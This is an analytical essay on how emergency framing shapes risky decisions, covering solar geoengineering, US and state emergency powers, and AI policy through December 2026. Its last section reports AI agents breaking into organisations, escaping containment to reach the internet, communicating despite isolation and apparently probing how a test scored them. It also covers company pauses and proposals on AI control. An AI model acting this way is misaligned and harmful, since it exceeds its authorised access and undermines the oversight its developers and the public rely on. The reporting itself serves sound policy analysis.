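A warning can be right even when the target it set is missed. The 2017 essay said that a goal would slip out of reach unless emissions began to fall, not that disaster would strike in 2020. For the 1.5°C goal, that warning now looks largely correct. Other warnings with deadlines were wrong. Reynolds cites Paul Ehrlich's 1968 prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. People who remember only that both deadlines passed may distrust the sound warning as much as the mistaken one.

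### Cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft or balloons would spray small particles into the upper atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in a similar way. The method would be fairly cheap and could stop warming quickly, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air. Scientists are also unsure how a long programme would affect the ozone layer, local weather and people's health.

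The possibility that a programme could stop widens the range of outcomes further. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If a programme offsetting 1°C of warming ended abruptly and that warming returned within ten years, the Earth would warm about five times as fast as its recent rate of roughly 0.2°C per decade, giving farmers and wildlife little time to adapt.

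The risk depends on how long the programme runs and how much warming it hides. If the chance of a permanent breakdown is 1 per cent a year, the chance over fifty years is about 40 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a few powerful countries could keep the chance low by agreeing on the programme and maintaining spare equipment. Governments could also reduce the damage from a breakdown by cutting emissions, which would leave less warming to hide.

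Forgoing solar geoengineering can also lead to widely different outcomes. If warming might trigger abrupt changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, a modest geoengineering programme could narrow the range of temperatures while widening the range of political and ecological outcomes. Whether geoengineering is the high-variance option therefore depends on the scale of the programme, how it might end and how dangerous the climate would be without it.

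### The argument from emergency

The case for using solar geoengineering in an emergency is that reflecting sunlight might be the only way to cool the Earth in time if an abrupt and terrible change were approaching. Cutting emissions slows warming only gradually, because the carbon dioxide already in the air remains there. On this view, a government could reasonably accept serious side effects, as a surgeon accepts the risks of an operation when the patient would otherwise die.

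Markusson, Ginn and colleagues (2014), in *‘In case of emergency press here’*, test this argument against the idea of necessity in international law. A state can sometimes excuse an otherwise unlawful act by showing that it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". Markusson and colleagues argue that this would be hard to show, because scientists have limited ability to predict abrupt climate changes.

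Waiting for better evidence might not help. Suppose signs that an ice sheet will collapse appear ten years before it is too late to save it. If scientists need six years to agree on what the signs mean, and governments need another six to accept a plan and carry it out, they will act two years too late. Markusson and colleagues think such delays make it tempting to act before anyone can show that the danger is imminent. But the argument for acting pre-emptively rests on even greater uncertainty, and they think it tends to close down debate. They expect the argument to persist and think it would be dangerous to ignore it.

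Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if its act would seriously damage an essential interest of other states. A large emitter whose programme shifted another country's rains might be barred on both grounds.

### Who accepts solar geoengineering?

Baum and colleagues surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries in 2022. Each participant read about one randomly chosen group of technologies and rated their support for research, small field trials and wider use. Average support for stratospheric injection was 3.33 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, compared with 4.43 for planting trees. People were less positive when they weighed the benefits of injection against its risks, with an average rating of 2.71, where 3 meant the two were about equal.

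People who worried more about climate change supported injection more, but so did people who felt more hopeful. A rise of one standard deviation in worry went with a rise of about 0.11 standard deviations in support, compared with about 0.13 for hope and only 0.04 for fear. If desperation were the main reason for support, hope should not predict it so well. These are correlations, and people reported their emotions after reading about the technologies. The random assignment shows only how reading about different technologies affected emotions. Those who read about reflecting sunlight were slightly less hopeful about the climate than those who read about ecosystem-based methods such as planting trees.

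Baum and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Sütterlin and Siegrist. In that study, people who felt more negatively about climate change viewed solar geoengineering more favourably, but only if they had not received information about it. Alarm may therefore increase support mainly among people who know little about the technology.

Critics often object that the prospect of solar geoengineering will weaken efforts to cut emissions. *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a game with 120 American students in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, players could invest up to 100 units to reduce a loss that threatened the whole group. From the sixth round, some groups could also use a free technology that stood for solar geoengineering. It reduced the loss if they had invested too little, but using too much was also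 costly.

Before the technology became available, both sets of players invested about 48 units on average. Afterwards, those who had the technology invested 41 and those without it invested 33. One explanation is that players wanted to give others less reason to overuse it. The game applied the highest level of the technology that any member chose, which was about 25 per cent above the best level for the group.

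This is good evidence that the option doesn't have to reduce cooperation, at least among students in a simple game. We can learn little from it about gambling, because Cherry and colleagues made the technology's effects certain. The overuse matters more for governments. If any country can act alone, the one that wants the most cooling decides for everyone, and the world may end up with a drastic measure that most governments would refuse.

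In an American survey experiment run in April 2024 and published in 2025, researchers gave 2,509 people a text about stratospheric injection, a text about cutting emissions, both or neither. They then asked whether people supported eight policies to cut emissions, such as a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. None of the texts had a clear effect on average support. The text on injection did make people more likely to think that, without cuts, the world might have to use unproven and harmful technologies. It described the method's risks as well as its benefits, which may explain why it did not make people complacent. In a 2019 study by Raimi and colleagues, a very optimistic description reduced support for emissions cuts.

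The source of a message may matter more than its wording. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024), a preprint, reports an experiment with 2,000 American voters. Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to support solar geoengineering when the information came from their own party. This party effect outweighed any effect of describing geoengineering as an addition to emissions cuts, a substitute for them or a threat to them.

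None of these studies isolates the effect of emergency framing. Researchers could do so by giving all participants the same account of solar geoengineering and its risks, but describing climate change to half of them as an emergency and to the other half as a serious long-term problem. Repeating the emergency message for several months would also show whether its effect wears off.

Hulme notes that parliaments in Britain, France, Ireland and Canada declared climate emergencies in 2019. By the end of 2025, none of these countries had used solar geoengineering to cool the climate. A British government agency had funded research on it, including small outdoor experiments, while the American states of Tennessee and Florida had banned its use. This suggests that calling something an emergency does not quickly make a government accept a drastic measure. The evidence is weak, though, because the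 British declaration was only a motion in the House of Commons and gave ministers no new powers.

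## What an emergency declaration changes

A formal emergency declaration can give officials options that were unlawful the day before and let one person choose among them, even if nobody's forecasts or attitude to risk have changed. In the example with three ministers, the government rejected the gamble by two votes to one, but took it once the minister who favoured it could decide alone. A speech that calls something an emergency, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's on AI, has no legal effect.

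Emergency declarations and risky decisions do not always go together. Carter had to declare an emergency to freeze Iranian assets in November 1979, but not to order the hostage rescue, because the president already commands the armed forces. His declaration is the oldest entry in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The list runs to June 2026, when the declaration was still in force, 45 years after the hostages came home.

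### Who decides, and on what grounds

About 90 per cent of the world's constitutions have rules for emergencies. These rules have to settle what counts as an emergency, who declares it, who ends it, who uses the extra powers, what those powers are and who checks that they are used legally. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compare 351 past and present constitutions in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of their 2024 book.

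Between 1950 and 2017, the share of emergency constitutions that let the head of state declare an emergency rose from 59 to 81 per cent. The grounds also became broader, and the share that mentioned disasters as grounds rose from 7 to 38 per cent. But the share that required someone else to approve the declaration also rose, from 44 to 56 per cent.

Constitutional rules on emergencies seem to affect when governments declare them. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) found that governments declare emergencies more readily when the rules make it easier, at least after natural disasters. Their results suggest that the rules constrain even governments that came to power in a military coup.

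American presidents can declare a national emergency without anyone's approval. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president makes the declaration and names the laws whose special powers he intends to use. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* points out that no law defines an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019) describes one as sudden, unforeseen and dangerous. Yet when President Donald Trump declared an emergency in April 2025 as the basis for new tariffs, its title referred to "large and persistent" trade deficits. A president who can declare an emergency over a chronic problem doesn't have to wait for a crisis to use drastic powers.

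### Which powers follow

In 1973 a Senate committee found about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary powers in an emergency, most of which applied only after a president declared one. A more recent list by the Brennan Center, which WBHM cites, has about 150.

These powers can matter a great deal to a government that needs to reach a threshold. If ordinary law permits only the steady measure, the government in the running example that needs 50 points is certain to fail after the crisis. A declaration that makes the gamble lawful gives it a 40 per cent chance of success, though it gives up 8 points on average. Emergency powers can also make safer measures possible, as when money for sandbags spares a town the choice between a flood and a hasty evacuation.

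Some of the powers that an emergency declaration unlocks have little to do with the danger. In February 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border, which let him use military construction funds for a wall. A president can also use more powers under an existing declaration without a new finding of danger. Trump declared an energy emergency on 20 January 2025. According to the Brennan Center, he expanded it in February 2026 with an order on coal power, and on a single day in April with five decisions under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production.

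State governors can have even broader powers. Depending on the state, they can restrict movement, redirect public money, and suspend laws or make temporary ones. In *Binding the Bound*, Weiss (2021) argues that state laws give governors almost all the power to make emergency rules, and that this may explain some of the resistance to COVID-19 rules.

### Which checks remain

A declaration reduces the number of bodies that can block a measure. The earlier bill that needed five approvals had a 33 per cent chance of passing. If an emergency law leaves the decision to one of the five bodies, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

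Other checks on the government survive an emergency declaration. The American Constitution allows the government to suspend the right to challenge a detention in court, but has no general exception for emergencies. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson warned that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Diamond (2026) quotes this warning in *One Emergency After Another* to argue that Congress and the courts should restrain Trump. But neither Congress nor the Supreme Court effectively restrained Abraham Lincoln when he enlarged the army and blockaded southern ports in 1861 without first asking Congress.

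In *The Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020) surveyed more than 100 countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often constrained national leaders during the COVID-19 pandemic. Courts insisted on proper procedure, weighed restrictions against rights, and sometimes ordered governments to do more against the virus. Many legislatures supervised the response or passed new laws.

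Ginsburg and Versteeg think checks on national leaders survived the pandemic partly because a pandemic moves slowly, information about it is spread among many people, and national leaders depend on local governments to carry out their policies. A leader facing an attack may need none of this help. Their survey is good evidence that checks can survive an emergency. It is weaker evidence of how strong those checks are, since a court may strike down one rule and leave a hundred others in place. The survey also covers only the first months of the pandemic.

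Court rulings also come too late to reverse some risky decisions. Judges can let a closed business reopen or release a detainee, but they can't undo a failed raid.

### How an emergency ends

Under the 1976 Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes only a published notice. A September 2024 notice, included in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, extends the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 for another year because "the terrorist threat continues".

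The Brennan Center's list includes 33 emergencies that presidents declared between 14 November 1979 and 14 September 2001. Their later histories, counted from the list, vary widely:

| What happened to the emergency | Number |
|---|---|
| Ended within five years | 13 |
| Ended after more than five years | 10 |
| Renewed at least once in the year to June 2026 | 9 |
| Apparently neither ended nor renewed | 1 |

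Some of the short emergencies ended only because a new declaration on the same subject replaced them. Carter declared the emergency in the last row on 17 April 1980, a week before the failed rescue, as he tightened the restrictions on dealings with Iran. He lifted the restrictions in January 1981 but left the emergency in place.

The number of US national emergencies in force has been growing. The Congressional Research Service counted 30 on 1 February 2019, according to Aftergood's *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (2019). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a higher, unofficial figure. Trump declared nine new emergencies between 20 January and 30 July 2025.

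Of the 33 early emergencies, 31 involved the same law on economic powers that Carter used, mostly to impose sanctions or control exports. A sanctions order may stay in force for decades and have fairly predictable effects, so the number of emergencies doesn't mean that the United States has dozens of gambles under way. But these emergencies do show how easily a president can renew one. In the clearest lapse on the list, apparently an oversight, an emergency over Iranian oil technically expired for two months in 2018 because the renewal was late.

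Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote. If 55 of 100 legislators want the emergency to end, it continues, because they need 67 votes to override. If the emergency instead needed the legislature's approval to continue, the same 55 could end it by voting no.

The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2020) reports that Congress tried and failed to end the 2019 border emergency. That emergency remained in force until President Joe Biden ended it in 2021. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, with a resolution that Biden signed. The ARTICLE ONE Act would have ended national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. It passed committees in both chambers in December 2024 with only one vote against. But the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supported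 the bill, later wrote in *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* that nobody had reintroduced it in the next Congress.

### The limits added after COVID-19

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, counts fifteen states that passed laws restricting their governors' emergency powers. In a sixteenth, Michigan, the state supreme court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. About 43 per cent of Americans live in these sixteen states.

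Pennsylvania's legislature could not override its governor's vetoes, so it proposed an amendment to the state constitution. Voters approved the amendment in May 2021, and emergencies there now end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders need the legislature's approval to last more than 30 days. Other states have prohibited particular measures, such as closing businesses or restricting religious gatherings.

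Time limits and prohibitions affect risk differently. A 21-day limit hardly constrains a measure that succeeds or fails overnight, but it can stop one that needs three months to work. It also gives a governor who expects the legislature to refuse an extension a reason to choose something fast, even if a slower plan would be safer. A prohibition removes an option however long the emergency lasts. That may prevent a reckless measure, but it could also rule out the least risky response to a new disease.

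Schwab, a former general counsel to the state of Pennsylvania, thinks many of these limits are a mistake. His example is a tornado that breaches a dam in Kentucky. The state's part-time legislature might have to return within 30 days to keep the recovery going. Federal aid could also stall, because in practice it depends on an active state declaration. Schwab argues that a governor can act and coordinate agencies faster than a legislature, and answers to voters across the whole state. He adds that in some states, the way electoral districts are drawn lets a party with a minority of the votes control the legislature.

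Schwab would rather have the legislature meet automatically when a governor declares an emergency, require more reporting, and let legislators change individual orders without ending the whole emergency. His argument is strong for the first days of a disaster but much weaker after several months, when legislators have had time to meet. He doesn't show that responses have become worse in the sixteen states, and suggests that future research could test this.

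### Emergencies and democratic decline

The case for limits also rests on a fear that leaders will use emergencies to stay in power. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. For example, if 2 in 100 democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, 3.5 in 100 would decline under an emergency. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 per cent.

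The researchers described the earlier version in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They used ratings by country experts to identify 54 cases of serious democratic decline or collapse, and took account of factors such as economic development and inequality. They gave Turkey after the failed coup of 2016 as an example of how an emergency can do harm. Once President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had declared an emergency, the constitution let him issue decrees with the force of law. His government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs.

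It is hard to tell how much of the link between emergencies and democratic decline is due to the declarations themselves. Suppose that one year in five is a crisis year, and that democracies decline in 3 per cent of crisis years and 1 per cent of calm years, whether or not an emergency is in force. If governments have an emergency in force in half of the crisis years and a tenth of the calm ones, democracies will decline in 2.1 per cent of emergency years and 1.2 per cent of other years. Decline would be about 70 per cent more common in emergency years, even though the declarations had no effect.

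Accounting for economic conditions removes only part of this problem. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may declare an emergency because it makes that easier. The Israel Democracy Institute dates the start of Hungary's rapid decline to 2010, when Viktor Orbán took office, and says later emergency powers sped it up. In such cases, the declaration is partly a result of the decline, though it can still do harm by letting the leader act faster.

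The reason for an emergency probably matters too, since an earthquake gives a government less excuse to arrest its critics than a coup attempt does. An early assessment of pandemic measures by V-Dem, a research institute that rates democracies, found 48 countries at high risk of democratic backsliding and 34 at medium risk. In another 47, the measures seemed unlikely to do lasting harm to democracy. These were forecasts, so they don't show how many countries became less democratic.

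### Do the powers shrink afterwards?

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that each crisis leaves governments permanently larger, because they expand during it and shrink only partly afterwards. This is called the ratchet effect. Econlib's *Government Growth* cites New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, as an example. If Higgs is right, a measure that a government adopts as temporary may become permanent.

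The evidence on spending is mixed. *Crises and government* (2018) found that government was larger five years after a currency crisis, and larger still after ten. That fits the claim that crises have lasting effects, but not the partial retreat that Higgs describes. The increase could also reflect growth that would have happened anyway. An Econlib post (2014) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the developed world's largest governments relative to its economy.

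Governments have also given up many emergency powers completely. Congress ended President Woodrow Wilson's 1917 emergency in 1921, along with other wartime measures. The law allowing presidents to control wages and prices in the early 1970s expired in 1974. The 1976 Act ended four old emergencies, including one from the 1933 bank crisis, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Even the American nuclear arsenal, which grew out of the Second World War and the Cold War, began to shrink in the mid-1960s. A symposium published by the Independent Institute tries to explain that reversal within Higgs's theory.

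After COVID-19, governors in the sixteen states had less emergency power than before the pandemic, so a leader's temporary powers don't always become permanent. Those that last tend to be the ones a president can renew alone, as with the sanctions emergencies. The wage and price controls ended without a vote to repeal them because Congress had written an expiry date into the law.

### A proposal for AI emergencies

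In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed rules for the emergency powers that governors might use after an AI incident. Cato argues that fear of AI could lead officials to use emergency powers before any real emergency, and that states should set limits in advance. Many state laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, so a governor might already be able to use them against an AI company. The table compares the proposal with the federal Act:

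| Step | National Emergencies Act | Cato's proposal for governors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an emergency | The president decides, with no legal definition | Objective, verifiable evidence, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved |
| Approval | None needed | The legislature must ratify within a short period, such as 14 days |
| Powers | Any emergency powers in the laws the president names | Only powers listed for AI incidents, without seizing property or suspending unrelated laws |
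| Renewal | A notice from the president each year | A new vote and new evidence each time |

Requiring an independent finding before a declaration could prevent many mistaken ones. If the governor in the earlier flood example could act only when a second, equally accurate and independent forecaster agreed, false alarms would fall from 891 to about 80, but nine more of the 100 floods would happen without a declaration. Requiring the second forecast is worthwhile unless a missed flood is more than 90 times as bad as a false declaration. Many people who worry about AI think a missed disaster could exceed that ratio by far. A technical body that relied on the company's own data would also be less independent than the second forecaster.

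Cato says that none of its rules would stop a governor from responding in the first hours of a real crisis. That is true of ratification and expiry dates, which take effect later, but may not be true of the evidence rule, since an independent body could need days to work out what an AI system had done. A state could solve this by letting the governor use a few reversible powers for 72 hours while the body investigates, and more drastic ones only after it reports.

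The 14-day limit raises the same disagreement as the laws passed after COVID-19. Cato's rule would end the emergency if the two chambers of a legislature couldn't agree. Schwab's approach would require legislators to meet but let the emergency continue without their approval. Cato's rule is safer if the main danger is a governor who overreacts, while Schwab's is safer if it is a legislature that cannot act.

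Listing the permitted powers in advance is probably the most useful part of the proposal and the hardest to get right. It would stop a governor from using an AI incident to suspend unrelated laws. But nobody knows exactly what such an incident will require, and if the list omits the one effective measure, the state would have to improvise. Federal law has a similar gap. The Civitas Institute, another think tank, argues that Congress did not write the Defense Production Act and related emergency laws to let the president vet AI models before their release.

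## What warnings and incidents have changed in AI policy

Since 2023, researchers and company heads have repeatedly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and in 2026 AI systems broke into computers without permission. By early December 2026, these warnings and incidents had led to many voluntary promises and a few binding rules, but the United States had adopted nothing as drastic as a ban.

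The table lists the main events. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, appear often because they are leading developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The developments in the fourth column came after the events beside them, but not necessarily because of them.

| Date | Warning or event | Measure sought | What came next | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
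| March 2023 | Open letter from the Future of Life Institute | A pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 | Companies trained more powerful models | No |
| May 2023 | Statement from the Center for AI Safety on the risk of human extinction | Global priority for the risk, but no specific measure | Company promises in July and a US executive order in October | Only the order, until January 2025 |
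| May 2024 | Two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resign | More attention to safety | Public reassurances from OpenAI | No |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Duties that increase with risk | Postponement of many duties in July 2026 | Yes |
| September 2025 | California adopts SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | A similar law in New York, effective from January 2027 | Yes |
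| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter from AI company employees | Control over the pace of AI progress | Calls for a slower pace from company leaders | No |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into the company Hugging Face | None | A two-week pause in some of OpenAI's training | No |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI model gains unauthorised internet access | None | A wider pause at OpenAI, which also shelves the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
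| 29 September 2026 | White House accord with six companies | Internal controls and outside auditors | Anthropic asks for legislation | No |
| November 2026 | US midterm elections | Limits on data centres | Voters pass 46 of 47 measures | Locally |
| 30 November 2026 | Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI | A federal law (Anthropic) or shared industry standards (OpenAI) | A speech by Senator Bernie Sanders two days later | No |
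| 2 December 2026 | Sanders calls AI a national emergency | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | A plan to reintroduce his bill in 2027 | No |

### Promises after the first warnings

Signatories of the March 2023 letter, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not quickly agree to a pause. Neither happened, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within months. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the May statement, which was easier to support because it did not commit anyone to any action.

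In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. That October, President Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Companies also made if-then commitments, which are promises to add safeguards or stop if a model reached a dangerous level of capability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends these commitments as first attempts that companies should keep revising, because a mature understanding of the risks could take decades. This approach lets companies adopt safeguards before the evidence is complete, but it also makes their promises easier to weaken. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked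 adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Warnings from inside companies had little visible effect at first. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, Leike complained that safety had come second to "shiny products". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) explains that Altman and OpenAI had chosen to release AI widely so that people could get used to it and find its flaws early. These aims may conflict, since people who are used to a technology may pay less attention to new flaws.

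### The laws that did pass

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, well before the open letters. Negotiators added stricter rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a popular product probably did more than any warning to put these models on the agenda. In July 2026 the EU postponed many duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

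American states regulated AI while Congress debated whether to let them. In 2025 Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei called the ban "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead (CNA, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from Trump's tax bill, but supporters kept trying to revive it.

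Some people worried about AI wanted to offer a deal in which Congress would regulate frontier models and states would lose much of their power to regulate AI. Anton Leicht, who advocated the deal, expected concerns about children and jobs to drown out concerns about catastrophe as the public paid more attention to AI. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* agreed with that forecast in October 2025 but opposed the deal. It argued that voters already wanted regulation, and that limiting state powers would probably need 60 Senate votes, which supporters would struggle to find.

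California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. These are low-variance measures, because they leave companies free to build what they like. The laws may also have less effect than their legal force suggests. The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one for its own use.

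### The summer and autumn of 2026

In June 2026, before the best-known incidents, Anthropic stopped treating transparency as sufficient. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes political institutions as slow-moving and calls for outside experts to test frontier models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. It also calls for a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had disrupted cybersecurity. The rules would cover only developers that trained models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

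In July, employees of frontier companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Few of the signatories seem to have wanted AI progress to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi writes that most of them wanted progress to be at least as fast as their opponents wanted, but feared that it would become enormously faster. He quotes Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to braking a car, and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine.

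The same month, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how a test was scoring them. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

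By early September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no company had solved AI control and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Amodei made a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and one of his two reasons was how fast AI had progressed since the summer.

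Later that month an OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in response, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

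The White House accord came a day later. Trump and the heads of six companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, he had said that the United States would not slow down. The accord resembles the visible but cautious steps that leaders take to avoid blame, though Trump may have thought voluntary controls were enough.

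### Two proposals on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants AI companies to slow down enough to develop the technology safely. He proposes a federal law with five parts:

- risk assessments when a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when it releases one
- compulsory testing and audits, with power for regulators to block a dangerous model
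- outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's
- a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to build its successor
- limits on training or releasing models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic is trying 14 days. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each new model, and all this work depends on help from the last one. A 14-day wait would lengthen each generation by about 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50 to 75 per cent. The real delay would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

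Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

OpenAI's essay of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes a limit on how far superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. The limit would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. To help measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n words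 that actually follow, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. This means it is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

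This was partly an old idea. In May 2023, Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever had argued that the public should decide democratically on limits for powerful AI (The Decoder, *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). They had also suggested that developers could agree on a maximum yearly growth in capability. Like many plans that pass through a policy window, the proposal predated the crisis that made it seem urgent.

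The two companies disagree mainly about who should decide. Anthropic wants public agencies to have the power to block models, whereas OpenAI's essay relies on an agreement between developers. OpenAI argues that a company slowing down alone cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. This is a good argument for shared rules, but companies would have the same problem under a shared promise that nobody verifies.

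Thezvi supports much of Amodei's plan but doubts it could be enforced. Developers already test their models, and a developer that wanted to mislead a regulator could write a risk report that revealed little. He also says companies have not given outside evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If he is right, even the most specific voluntary commitment made in September had weakened within three months.

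### Sanders's speech and the polls

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He cited warnings from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, who estimates a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* lists the incidents he mentioned, including an OpenAI agent breaking into Australia's healthcare system and recent disruptions to banking, email and air travel.

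Sanders wanted a pause in AI development before the incidents of 2026. *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* (Bowden) describes an interview in late 2025 in which he spoke mainly about jobs. The incidents therefore can't explain his position, though they may have changed how he argued for it. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that he was preparing for a political fight over AI's existential risks before the 2028 presidential election.

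Sanders's bill has a better chance of a hearing in 2027 because Democrats will control the Senate, as Gioino (2026) points out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. It still has little chance of becoming law soon, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto this one.

Sanders said that Americans were on his side. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. People can mean very different things by "moderate". One person may use it for a 2 per cent chance of extinction because the harm would be so great, and another for a chance of about 50 per cent. The answers also don't show whether respondents would support a pause. To find out whether the warnings had changed opinion, pollsters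 would need to have asked the same question, with the same answer choices, before and after them.

Other figures in the speech concern different questions. Gallup found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* quotes Sanders's claim that 81 per cent thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. Many people oppose data centres because of how much electricity the centres use, so the 46 local votes to restrict them are weak evidence of fear of extinction. Leicht's forecast was half right. Ordinary concerns produced most of the votes, but a leading senator still campaigned on human survival.

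### Would a clear warning help?

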